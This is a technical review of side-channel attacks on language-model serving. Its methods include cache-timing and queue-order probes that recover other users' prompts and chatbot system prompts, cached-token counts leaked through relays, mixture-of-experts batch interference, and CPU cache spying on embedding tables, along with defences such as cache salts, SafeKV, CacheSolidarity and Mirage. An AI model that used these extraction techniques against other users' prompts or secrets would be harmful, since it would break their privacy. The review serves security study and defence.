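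An attacker can't check a doubtful measurement by repeating it. The server caches the attacker's guess, so the second attempt will match whether or not the victim sent that text. Clearing the cache between attempts would remove the guess, but it would also delete the victim's prompt.

### Recovering system prompts by timing

Song and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing a target they could reload. They attacked a chatbot's system prompt, which the chatbot sends to the server with every user's message. The attacker clears the cache by filling it with irrelevant requests, sends the chatbot an ordinary message to put the system prompt back in the cache, and then sends a guess directly to the server. The attacker can repeat these steps as often as it likes, which it couldn't do with a question that another user sent only once.

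The attacker needs direct access to the server behind the chatbot, the same tokeniser as the model, and a collection of similar system prompts. The researchers took 200 secret prompts from a collection of more than 350,000 synthetic ones and trained the attacker's guessing model on the rest. The server ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the SGLang serving software, and the attacker connected over a local network.

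With a single measurement, the attacker recognised 88% of one-token matches, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Combining ten measurements raised the detection rate to 99% and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.3%. The attacker paired each measurement with a control prompt that could not match, so each guess took 20 requests. At an average of 5.57 guesses per token, this gives the 111 queries per token mentioned earlier.

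The total therefore seems to leave out the requests that clear the cache. Clearing it took 15 requests and about five seconds. If the attacker did this before every measurement of a guess, each token would require more than 800 additional requests and take nearly five minutes.

The paper reports an average recovery accuracy of 89.0%, but this isn't the share of the text that the attack recovered. The attacker gave up on a token after 80 guesses. Even on the 100 prompts where the attack did best, it recovered an average of only 11.6 tokens, roughly the opening sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. System prompts often open with a general description of the assistant's role, so a dozen tokens may reveal little that a competitor couldn't guess. Song and colleagues attribute the limited recovery to their guessing model, which they trained for only a few hours.

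### Reading the order of responses

PromptPeek, the attack by Wu and colleagues, relies on the order in which the server answers requests, so it does not need to measure fractions of a millisecond. When several requests were waiting, SGLang by default served those with the longest match in the cache first, so that it could reuse stored results before discarding them. One extra matching token could therefore move a request ahead of many others. The attacker sends its guesses together with filler requests whose place in the queue it can predict. If one guess is right, the server answers it well before the others.

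The researchers ran the attack against a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on one A100. They varied what the attacker knew and used three kinds of prompt: templates with blanks to fill in, role-play requests, and single instructions. The table gives the share of prompts whose unknown text the attacker fully recovered, followed by the average number of guesses per token.

| What the attacker knows | Templates with blanks | Role-playing | Instructions |
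|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 31%, 212 guesses | 78%, 126 guesses | 90%, 172 guesses |
| The template, but not the user's input | 94%, 132 guesses | 99%, 68 guesses | 99.7%, 50 guesses |
| The input and response, but not the template | about 55%, 59 guesses | 98%, 21 guesses | 99.5%, 18 guesses |

The paper's headline success rates of 95%, 99% and 98% for the three levels of knowledge are higher because they count partial recovery as success. The difference is large for an attacker who knows nothing.

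The numbers of guesses exclude filler requests, and the figure of 60 requests that revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height probably does too. The server processed 16 requests together, and by the paper's description, the filler on each side of a guess has to exceed that number. Testing 60 guesses one at a time would therefore take about 2,000 requests, although an attacker could reduce this by testing several at once. A provider would be more likely to notice this many requests than 60 isolated ones.

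More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, and a few difficult ones account for the high averages. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Names and unusual nouns, which are often what makes a prompt private, are the hardest to guess.

Pennas and colleagues hid personal details in four collections of prompts and had an existing language model fill them in without using a cache. It succeeded for 23% to 53% of the prompts that contained such details. But their software also counted public figures and the places and dates of well-known events as personal details, and a model can guess those more easily than a patient's name.

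PromptPeek also worked best on a lightly loaded server. It recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, their requests filled the memory and pushed out the target prompt. Newer models often store less data per token, so prompts stay in memory longer. On a Llama 3 model with this design, the attacker recovered all 153 role-playing prompts in full, even without background knowledge.

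A public service would spread its customers over many machines, and the attacker's guesses might never reach the one that holds the victim's prompt. Wu and colleagues did not test this setup. Some serving systems send requests to the machine whose cache best matches them, which would help an attacker as well as ordinary customers.

### Filling in a known form

Zheng and colleagues dealt with whole-block matching by attacking an application whose prompts have a fixed structure. Users of their simulated medical service fill in a form with six fields, including age, gender, medical history and symptoms. The service inserts the entries into a prompt template in a fixed order, so an attacker who knows the template can guess one field at a time and fill the later ones with random text.

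The response time shows how far the match extends. For a prompt of n tokens of which the first k match, Zheng and colleagues model the time to first token as

time ∝ n × (n − k)

A prompt that matches halfway should take about half as long as one that doesn't match at all. With 800-token prompts, the attacker could calculate the exact number of matching blocks 86% of the time and identify the matching fields 97% of the time. It could still identify the fields when it miscounted by one block, because most fields covered several.

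The attacker learned which guesses to make from about 16,000 records that the researchers had extracted from real conversations between patients and doctors. The records show, for example, which illnesses are common at a given age and which symptoms accompany them. The tests used vLLM on the researchers' own machines and limited the attacker to five minutes and 5,000 requests per minute.

The attack recovered the exact illness for 62% of users but the exact symptoms for only 13.5%. It recovered the complete form for 12.5%, which suggests that the symptoms were the main obstacle. An illness often has a standard name, while people can list and describe their symptoms in many ways. In the same study, an attack on a legal advice service that used semantic caching recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of requests, depending on the test.

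### Which providers shared caches

The researchers ran these attacks on servers they had set up themselves, except for the attack on the document summariser. In August 2024, Song and colleagues sent repeated requests to 11 commercial services and got faster responses from seven. They do not describe switching accounts between requests, so the test shows that the seven services stored prompts but not that they shared the stored results between users.

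Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for sharing directly at 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account, playing the attacker, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. For comparison, they also timed entirely new prompts. They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

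D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of possible matches that got a first token within time t, and F_miss(t) is the share for new prompts. Without caching, the two distributions would be the same and D would usually be small. Gu and colleagues inferred caching only if a gap as large as the one they observed would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

To find out who shared a cache, the researchers ran the test first with one user as both victim and attacker, then with two users in the same organisation, and finally with two users in different organisations. They moved on to the next setup only after detecting caching in the previous one.

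| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| Between unrelated customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama models); OpenAI and Microsoft Azure (an embedding model) |
| Within one organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache globally. The results for Claude and GPT-4o mini agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had documented. Failing to detect caching doesn't prove that a service had none. DeepSeek's responses confirmed that it was reusing stored results, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in timing. Song and colleagues found a clear difference on DeepSeek with documents more than twice as long.

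Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the leak in its embedding model before the paper came out.

The audit also showed that the embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, is a decoder if it is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. OpenAI had not published the design. In a decoder, each token's internal values don't depend on later tokens, so results stored for the beginning of a text can be reused when the ending changes. In an encoder, those values depend on the whole text, so a new ending makes the stored results useless. OpenAI's model responded faster to a text with a beginning it had already processed and a new ending. The embeddings changed with the endings,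 so OpenAI was not merely returning stored outputs. An attacker needs only one account to learn this, so separating customers' caches would not prevent it.

### From detecting a match to reading a prompt

The audit shows that strangers shared caches, but it does not show that anyone could read a stranger's prompt. Its test prompts had 4,750 tokens in common, and by Song and colleagues' estimate, a match of that length saves 4,750 times as much time as a one-token match. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of that ratio, so confirming a single extra token would take more than 20 million times as many measurements at the same noise level.

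Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts but failed because they could not reliably detect one additional matching token. They think attacks like Song and colleagues' are unlikely to threaten real users for now, because those attacks ran without internet delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect, and required clearing the cache. They do not rule out better attacks, especially when the attacker knows the template around a user's personal details.

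Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTILEAK*, argue that earlier studies underestimated the risk by using poor guesses. OptiLeak uses the same queueing signal as PromptPeek but trains the attacker's guessing model in two stages. The researchers first train the model on public text in the victim's field, such as medicine or finance. They then find the words it still ranks low and train it to prefer them to its confident wrong guesses. The table shows the average number of requests per recovered token with a three-billion-parameter guessing model.

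| Victim's prompts | No training | First stage only | Both stages | Trained on finance by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 42 | 26 | 22 | 52 |
| Biomedical research questions | 629 | 221 | 209 | 967 |
| Financial questions | 241 | 21 | 19 | does not apply |

The paper's main figure, a 12.48-fold reduction, comes from the financial questions. Ordinary training in the first stage achieved an 11.6-fold reduction by itself, so the new method added little there. The attack succeeded on 90% of these prompts within 1,000 requests, compared with 2% for an untrained model.

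Wang and colleagues got their best results when the training text came from the same collection as the victim's prompts. An attacker would usually have less suitable data. When they trained the model on one medical collection and tested it on the other, the number of requests fell by only 23% to 28%. Preparing the model for the wrong field made the attack worse than not preparing it at all. They also assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a cache on a laboratory server.

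Sun and colleagues found that customers of commercial services could still share a cache in 2026. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. But many people reach these models through a relay, a company that forwards requests to several providers. If a relay sends all its customers' requests through one account, the provider treats those customers as one.

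Sun and colleagues ran five open-source relay programs, none of which gave customers separate provider accounts by default. When customers shared an account, those of each program could detect one another's prompts on both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, they found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 models they tested, which accounted for about a third of the eligible traffic.

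An attacker can probe a shared cache without measuring time, because providers report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, since these tokens cost less. Providers intend to report this number, but they do not intend it to reveal anything about another customer's prompts, so it is still a side channel. It also lacks the noise that makes timing attacks difficult.

A test used two accounts, A and B, and four requests. A sent a new prompt, B sent the same prompt, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated one. If the accounts shared a cache, the provider reported cached tokens only for the second and third requests. A's repeat showed that the provider had cached the prompt, and B's unrelated prompt showed that it didn't report cached tokens for every request.

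On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret text they had planted. They repeated the procedure without a victim to make sure they were not detecting their own guesses. The text carried 16 bits of information, equivalent to four equally likely options at each position. Guessing it whole would take up to 65,536 attempts, while guessing it position by position takes at most 32. Real prompts have far more options at each position, and the attack also depended on precise token counts and on the relay using the same route throughout.

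## Keeping shared caches from revealing prompts

A shared cache is safe when nothing an attacker measures depends on what other customers have written. Suppose a victim might send either of two texts, v or v′, of the same length and at the same moment. Let O be everything the attacker can measure about its own requests: the response times, the order of the responses and any count of cached tokens that the provider reports. A defence should ensure that, whatever the attacker sends,

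P(O | v) = P(O | v′)

The standard compares only prompts of the same length sent at the same moment, so it excludes the slowdown that any busy customer causes, whatever the text says. Giving each customer a separate cache meets this standard but forces the server to repeat work. Three newer designs, SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage, avoid some of this repetition but give a weaker guarantee.

### Separate caches and cache salts

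The serving program vLLM can keep customers apart inside a single cache. It identifies each stored block of tokens by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tokens in the block and the hash of the block before it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes an optional "cache salt", an extra value that goes into the first hash:

h₀ = H(salt, tokens in the first block)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

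Each hash depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes all of them. Two customers with different salts can send the same 5,000 tokens and never match each other's blocks. Customers with the same salt, such as colleagues at one company, still reuse each other's cached blocks.

The salt is sent with the request, so the operator has to control who sets it. If an application used each customer's name as the salt and let users fill in the field, an attacker could enter the victim's name. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, proposes computing the salt on the server from the customer's authenticated identity and a secret key, and tests this in simulation. Salts do not work for semantic caches, because two similar questions stay similar whatever the salt. For these caches, the operator has to limit each search to the customer's own stored questions.

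### The cost of computing the same prefix again

On an Nvidia A100, Addagada measured a time to first token of 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed a 2,119-token prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was cached. If each customer has a separate cache, everyone who uses the same instructions waits the longer time at least once, and the server stores a copy of the cached prefix for each of them.

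How much cache reuse is lost by isolating users from one another depends on how often their prompts repeat text from other users' prompts. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found a reuse rate of 25% between users and 7% within one user's requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a set of multi-turn chats, the rates were 9% and 31%, so isolation would have lost much less of the reuse. In their first tests, isolation lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion.

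Isolation slows responses more when the server is busy. In one *Mirage* test, 64 customers shared a prefix. At 8 requests per second, isolation raised the time to first token only from 86 milliseconds to 88. At 16 requests per second, it raised the time from 542 milliseconds to 1,858, because the repeated computation kept the graphics processor busy while other requests queued.

*Mirage* expresses the lost capacity as

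requests per second with sharing / requests per second with isolation = 1 + h × p / w

where h is the share of requests that lose a match, p is the processor time needed to recompute the prefix, and w is the average processor time per request with sharing. If half of all requests lose a prefix that takes 60 milliseconds, and a request otherwise needs 50, sharing allows 1.6 times as many requests. Tests on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters gave about the same ratio.

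An operator could avoid much of this slowdown by adding the salt only where customers' prompts begin to differ. Addagada estimates that with 2,000 tokens of common instructions and 119 private tokens, this would keep 93% of the time that full sharing saves. This approach is safe only if the common part is public, because anyone who shares the cache could still probe for a developer's confidential system prompt. Somebody also has to decide where the private part starts, and if software does this by scanning for personal information, whatever it misses can leak.

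### Sharing only text that looks harmless

SafeKV, the design by Chu and colleagues, depends on such a scan. It first treats every new block as private to the customer who sent it. A background process then decides whether other customers may reuse the block:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers.
2. A language model with one billion parameters looks for personal information that the rules missed.
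3. If that model is unsure, the service's main model reviews the text together with the recent conversation.

Responses do not wait for these checks, so a slow check only delays sharing. In multi-turn chats, isolation lengthened the time to first token by 50% on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and by 118% on DeepSeek-R1, compared with full sharing. SafeKV lengthened it by 12% and 34%, respectively. Chu and colleagues also probed for prompts that contained personal information. In more than 94% of the time windows tested, the attacker could not reliably tell cache hits from misses.

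SafeKV can meet the standard above only for text that it keeps private. Chu and colleagues calculate the chance of a leak by multiplying the error rates of the three checks. But fewer than 8% of requests reach the third check, so when the small model is confident and wrong, the text goes straight into the shared cache. On longer prompts that were sensitive only in context, the small model was right about half the time, compared with more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

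Because SafeKV's code was not public, Pennas and colleagues built their own version and found that it missed indirect clues such as "I work in the only bakery in the city".

Chu and colleagues reply that a mistake exposes text only briefly, because SafeKV can stop sharing a block. It tracks the ratio of different users to hits for each block. However, they describe two opposite triggers. In their design description, SafeKV stops sharing when the ratio rises on a block that few people had used before. In their security analysis and experiment, it stops when the ratio falls, as it does when one account sends many probes. An attacker who spread the probes over many accounts would keep the ratio high and avoid the second trigger.

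Even a perfect detector of personal information would leave some secrets exposed. In the earlier law firm example, the company accounts contain nothing private, but an attacker who found them in the cache would still learn that the firm was interested in the company.

### Isolating a prefix after someone else reuses it

CacheSolidarity, the design by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer created each cached block and detects when another customer reuses it, without examining what the text means. Suppose a support service puts the same instructions before each customer's name, and Alice's prompt is in the cache. If Bob then sends the same instructions with a different name, the server reuses Alice's blocks up to the point where the prompts differ. CacheSolidarity then flags the last block the prompts share. From then on, only Alice can reuse her blocks beyond the flag, though everyone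 can still reuse the instructions.

Like Bob's prompt, an attacker's first wrong guess flags the block that comes before Alice's name, so a later correct guess produces no match. Because the flag applies to the block rather than to an account, opening more accounts does not give the attacker more guesses.

The tests used ten users, one of them an attacker. On average, CacheSolidarity stayed within 5% to 10% of the performance of full sharing. Compared with isolation, it achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency.

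CacheSolidarity still does not protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag, or stop an attacker whose first guess is right. In Pennas and colleagues' four collections of prompts, their language model guessed right on the first try for 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts, and at most 1.4% of prompts had a secret in the first block. An attacker with a model trained on the victim's field would probably guess right on the first try more often.

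The CacheSolidarity paper also states a theorem much like the standard above, but it proves less than intended. It assumes that the attacker's request does not match the first stored block. In a prefix cache, such a request cannot match any later block either, so the attacker would see only misses even without the defence. An attack on Alice's name always begins by matching the instructions, so the theorem does not cover it. The case for CacheSolidarity therefore rests on the reasoning about flags and on the experiments.

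CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take similar times. In one test, no attack succeeded when the operator allowed this only if the distributions of hit and miss times overlapped by at least about 60%. But if the provider reports cached tokens, switching off is unsafe at any load.

### Delaying responses once probing starts

Mirage leaves every prefix in the shared cache and hides the speed of a match from accounts that seem to be guessing. For each account, it scores the different continuations that follow a sensitive prefix, such as a patient's record. With the default settings, each new continuation changes the score to

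new score = old score × 0.995^(seconds since the last request) + 1

The first continuation is served at normal speed. A second one soon afterwards raises the score above the threshold of 1, and Mirage begins to delay the responses. The operator chooses which prefixes are sensitive and can include every prefix on a private service, since tracking the score adds almost no delay.

The delay makes a hit look like a slow miss. Mirage estimates how long a prompt of that length would currently take without a match, picks a target in roughly the slowest 3% of such times, and holds the first token until then. It delays all later tokens by the same amount so that they don't pile up behind the first and arrive in a burst that reveals the hit. When several probes arrive together, it shuffles the responses, which removes the signal that Wu and colleagues used.

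On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, an honest user's first request took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without a defence, while requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. In the test with 64 customers at 16 requests per second, the time to first token was 611 milliseconds, compared with 1,858 under isolation. But the scoring rule does not distinguish an attacker from a doctor who asks two different questions about one record in quick succession, so the answer to the doctor's second question would also arrive late.

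*Mirage* tested its defense against three attacks on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. The defense reduced the success rate from 92.4% to 0.2% for Song and colleagues' method, from 59.4% to 0.4% for Zheng and colleagues' method, and from 68.8% to zero for OptiLeak. Isolation reduced the rates by about as much.

### What Mirage proves

The attacker in the proof is an ordinary customer who can open accounts, send any prompts, flush the cache with irrelevant requests and time every token it receives, but cannot see inside the server. The proof covers only timing, so a provider that used Mirage but still reported cached tokens would reveal the match that the delay was meant to hide. Isolation avoids this problem by preventing the match.

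The main theorem sets a minimum number of probes. Let H be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits, and N₁ the number of probes that Mirage answers without delay. Let δ be the most that the timing of hits and misses can still differ once the delay begins, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If each undelayed probe reveals at most one bit, recovering the secret without error takes at least

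k ≥ N₁ + (H − N₁) / δ

probes. The result depends on three assumptions:

- Mirage counts every guess under the same sensitive prefix and delays all the responses after the first N₁.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the match.
- The arrival times of the first token differ between hits and misses by no more than δ.

The theorem does not supply δ, so *Mirage* estimated it by training a classifier to tell delayed hits from misses. The classifier scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, which the paper converts to a δ of about 0.06. A better classifier could reveal a larger difference, so this estimate is not an upper limit. On the DeepSeek model, classifiers that also used the gaps between tokens scored up to 0.63. The same conversion gives a δ of 0.26, though some of that may be chance, because the score counts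 deviations from 0.5 in either direction.

For a secret with a million equally likely values, H is about 20 bits. With one undelayed probe, the theorem's minimum is about 318 probes if δ is 0.06 and about 74 if it is 0.26. A real attack would probably need many more, but the theorem alone does not show that recovering such a secret is impractical. Mirage also relies on the victim's prompt leaving the cache before the attacker can finish.

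### One guess, many accounts and long waits

Addagada points out that an attacker who only wants to check whether a known value, such as an account number, is in the cache needs just one request. The law firm's rival is in this position because it already has the document. Under CacheSolidarity, its first probe would find the match, and under Mirage's default settings, the response would come back at full speed.

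*Mirage* argues that one undelayed guess cannot recover a secret with many possible values, since the guess is no more likely to be right than it was before the attack. This holds for a password or a long account number, but not for a detail with two possible values, because a wrong guess reveals the other value. The theorem also gives a minimum of one probe when H = 1 and N₁ = 1. A provider can have Mirage delay the first request too, but in the Llama test this raised an honest user's wait from 150 milliseconds to 417.

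Extra accounts are a more serious problem for Mirage, because each registered account gets its own undelayed guess, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000. Anonymous users share one allowance, so changing network addresses does not help. The paper asserts that scoring by account still stops attacks across accounts, which is hard to reconcile with separate allowances. A single allowance for everybody would prevent this, but in a stress test of that option, Mirage delayed 93% of honest requests for a shared prefix, slowing them from 25 milliseconds to 87.

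An attacker can also wait for the score to fade between guesses. *Mirage* tested an extreme case on a small Qwen model by resetting the score before each guess and keeping the victim's prompt in the cache throughout. The attack then succeeded 76.5% of the time. *Mirage* argues that these conditions conflict on a real server, because the attacker would have to wait minutes for each guess while other customers' requests pushed out the victim's prompt. Whether they do depends on how long the provider keeps entries. If prompts stayed in the cache for 12 hours, an attacker could make 72 guesses ten minutes apart.

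### What providers do now

The large providers mostly rely on isolation. OpenAI states in its current documentation that organisations do not share caches with one another. Pennas and colleagues list the boundaries for the other services in the table.

| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users within one organisation |
| Anthropic | Users within one workspace |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Users within one subscription |
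| Amazon Bedrock | Users within one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users within one project |
| vLLM | Everyone on the server, unless the operator sets salts |

Some hosts give customers some control over caching. W&B's *Prefix caching* describes a service for hosted models that caches prompts automatically and lets customers control cache isolation with a salt.

These boundaries do not separate the users of one chatbot, or the customers of a relay that sends all its requests through one account. For these cases, OpenAI lets a developer attach a different key to each customer's requests and says this helps prevent "cache-hit probing". The key is optional, and separating customers can raise costs because the same prefix must be stored once for each customer. On recent models, storing a prefix costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back usually costs 0.1 times that price. If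 100 customers each send ten requests with the same prefix while it remains in the cache, the prefix costs about twice as much with separate keys as with a shared cache. If each customer sends only one request, it costs about 11 times as much.

Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI also looks for stored prefixes only at certain boundaries, mainly the ends of messages and points that the developer marks. A guess that gets only the first half of a private message right would usually find no match. OpenAI presents these boundaries as a way to control costs, but they should also make it much harder to recover a message one token at a time. Someone who already has the whole message and shares a cache with its sender could still confirm that it was sent.

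## Attackers who share a batch or a processor with the victim

Two customers with separate caches may still have their requests processed in one batch, and two programs on a computer usually share its processor. In laboratory tests, attackers who shared a batch or a processor with the victim have recovered almost complete responses and full credit card numbers. These attacks require access that a network observer or an ordinary customer does not have, and no deployed service is known to give attackers the access they need for the batch attack.

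### How one user's tokens displace another's

In most language models, the requests in a batch do not affect one another's outputs, but in a mixture-of-experts model they can. Some layers of such a model contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each token suits each expert. Only a few experts process each token, so the model can be very large without needing much more computation per token.

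To spread the work evenly, some designs give every expert room for a fixed number of tokens:

K = γ × B × L / N

Here B requests of L tokens each share N experts, and γ is the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 100 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert has room for 400 tokens. When an expert is full, any further tokens sent to it skip it and go on to the next layer, which usually does little harm to the text.

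Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed how an attacker could worsen another user's response by exploiting the limit on how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. In their experiments, experts filled up in batch order, so an attacker whose requests came first could take the places that a later user's tokens needed.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can use the same interference to read a prompt. The attack requires expert-choice routing, in which each expert ranks all the tokens in the batch and takes the K with the highest scores. Suppose a victim's message begins "diab" and the attacker already knows "dia". The attacker sends "dia" followed by a guess at the next letter, along with filler text that leaves the expert room for only one more token. If the guess is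 "b", the attacker's last token and the victim's follow the same text and get the same score, so the expert takes whichever comes first in the batch.

The attacker then sends everything again with the two messages in the opposite order. If the guess is correct, the attacker's token gets the place in only one of the two orders, which changes the model's output for the attacker's message. If the guess is wrong, the higher-scoring token gets the place both times. The change is a side channel because the attacker's output is supposed to depend only on the attacker's prompt, and the attack is active because the attacker's tokens compete with the victim's.

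### What the batch attack requires

Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words, using up to about 100 queries per letter on average. An attacker who already suspects the whole message can confirm that guess with two queries.

The test was much easier than reading a real prompt. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled out one letter at a time, so each guess had only 27 options. The researchers attacked the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer. They added expert-choice routing themselves and rounded some internal values so that ties would occur. The number of queries grows in proportion to the vocabulary size. With Mixtral's full 32,000 tokens, trying the options in order would take about 120,000 queries per token, and longer messages would take more. Ranking the guesses with a language model could reduce this number.

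The attacker also has to work out which experts processed its token, by comparing the output with results from its own copy of the model. A model with D layers of N experts has up to 2^(D×N) combinations to check. That is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts and about 10^77 for all 32 layers of Mixtral.

Besides having a copy of the model, the attacker must control the order of the batch and keep the victim's message in the same batch as its own messages through every repetition. Yona and colleagues call these capabilities unrealistic and the attack currently infeasible against real systems. They expect later work to relax the conditions, for example by targeting the last layer, where the attacker might not need to trace the path through the experts.

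*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) states the danger more strongly, saying that Yona and colleagues found isolation broken in some widely used mixture-of-experts architectures. But in Yona and colleagues' test, Mixtral leaked only after they had changed its router. The 2025 paper also describes a more efficient way to steal from a batch, where someone tampers with the model's design so that one user's output contains another's. This is a backdoor rather than a side channel because the attacker reads the stolen text directly.

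Yona and colleagues propose, as their main defence, keeping different users' data independent within a batch. If an expert's choice among one user's tokens never depended on another user's tokens, the attack would have nothing to exploit. They also suggest randomising the experts' capacity, the order of the batch or the routing. This would disrupt the exact placement that the attack needs, but an attacker who could repeat the measurement might average out some of the randomness.

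Routing can also reveal text to an attacker who has no request in the batch. Different tokens activate different experts, which leaves traces in the hardware's timing and memory use. *MoEcho* (Ding and Xu, 2025) exploited these traces on both CPUs and GPUs, and reports success rates of 99.8% in inferring patients' private inputs from healthcare records and 92.8% in reconstructing responses. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) assumes the attacker already has the routing choices, so it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. It advises operators to treat routing records as sensitive, which would include any kept for debugging.

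### How one program learns what another has read

The operating system stops one program from reading another's private memory, but the two share the processor's cache, a small store of recently read data. When two programs open the same model file, the system often keeps only one copy in memory. A spy program can then use the technique described earlier, clearing data from the cache and timing its own next read of that data. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) reports that a read took about 100 processor cycles if the data was in the cache and 370 if it was not.

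The spy watches the model's embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token. Row t is at

address of row t = start of table + t × size of one row

The model file's public format gives the embedding table's start and row size, so a spy that sees which row the model fetched can identify the token. The model fetches a row for every token of the prompt and also for the tokens it generates, because each one becomes input for the next step. The attack therefore exposes both the prompt and the response.

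The main processor can leak information even when a graphics processor runs the model. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that memory shared between the two kinds of processor keeps the table accessible to the attack. Gao and colleagues give the simpler explanation that most software for running models locally leaves the table lookup to the main processor because it takes little computation there. Their tests support this. The attack worked on ten programs when the main processor did all the work and on nine of them when a graphics processor helped. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers, did the lookup on the graphics processor.

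### Recovering responses and prompts

Gao and colleagues ran the spy program on a desktop computer alongside llama.cpp, a popular program for running local models, and tested five models of about 3 to 10 billion parameters. The recovered responses averaged 94.8% character-level similarity to the originals. Decoding produces tokens at such regular intervals that the attacker can use the timing to correct many errors. A false detection tends to fall between two expected token times, while a missed token leaves a gap twice as long as usual. The attacker fine-tuned a language model on simulated traces to make these corrections.

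Prompts are harder to recover because the model looks up all their tokens almost at once. The spy gets a jumbled list of words, in which "A chased B" looks the same as "B chased A". A second language model puts the list in order, using the recovered response as a guide. The average character match was 82.7% for prompts averaging 24 tokens, but only 32% to 34% for prompts averaging about 180 to 210 tokens.

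The paper also reports that the attack succeeded on 99.9% of prompts, counting any cosine similarity above 0.77 as a success. A comparison in the same paper shows how little that figure says about the prompt's own trace:

| Evidence used to reconstruct the prompt | Character match | Cosine similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered response only | 55.2% | 91.5% | 95.8% |
| Recovered response and the prompt's trace | 76.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% |

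An attacker who has the response can easily guess the general meaning of the question. The trace mainly adds the question's exact words, including names that the response may not repeat.

Adiletta and Sunar used a simpler method, checking a chosen list of tokens in a loop. A longer list covers more of the vocabulary, but each pass takes longer, and a token's row may leave the cache before the spy returns to it. On English text, watching about 150 to 250 tokens worked best, recovering up to 40% of a response in one attempt. The list came from the most common words in film dialogue, so much of that 40% would have been words such as "the" and "to". Gao and colleagues watched the whole vocabulary by dividing it between several threads. Their character match fell by only about 10 percentage points without the language model that cleaned up the response, so the 40% figure seems to reflect a limit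 of checking tokens in a loop rather than a limit on what the cache leaks.

Adiletta and Sunar's method did better on a secret that most attacks in earlier sections could not recover. A user asked the model to write code containing an API key, a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits that works like a password. Such strings break into short tokens from a small set, so the spy can cover most of them by watching a short list of tokens. The spy recovered 80% to 90% of the key on average from one response. The three to six missing digits would leave about 4,000 to 17 million possible keys if the spy knew where the gaps were. Recovering the whole key took 18 exchanges when the spy watched 200 tokens and 9 when it watched 400, so the key had to keep reappearing in the conversation.

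### Protecting a model on a shared machine

In these attacks, a spy program is already running on the victim's computer. Gao and colleagues imagine it hidden inside a harmless-looking application. It needs no special privileges, but it must be able to open the model file or find another way to share its memory. Adiletta and Sunar also consider cloud servers, where the attacker and victim would have to be on the same physical processor and the operator would have to let them share memory, for example by merging identical pages.

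Gao and colleagues consider three defences:

- The software can load a private copy of the model for each program. In llama.cpp this slowed loading by 17% and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies ran at once. It does not help if the operating system later merges identical pages.
- The system can allow only approved programs to share the model's memory. The researchers prefer this option, but the local software they examined did not offer it.
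- The processor can reserve part of its cache for the model. Intel's technology for this is mostly limited to server processors, while people usually run local models on consumer ones.

Adiletta and Sunar add that the model could read random rows of the table to hide the real ones, or make every lookup follow the same pattern. Both defenses would slow the model down, and Adiletta and Sunar did not test either. They also say that turning off page merging would remove a common source of shared memory but reduce performance.

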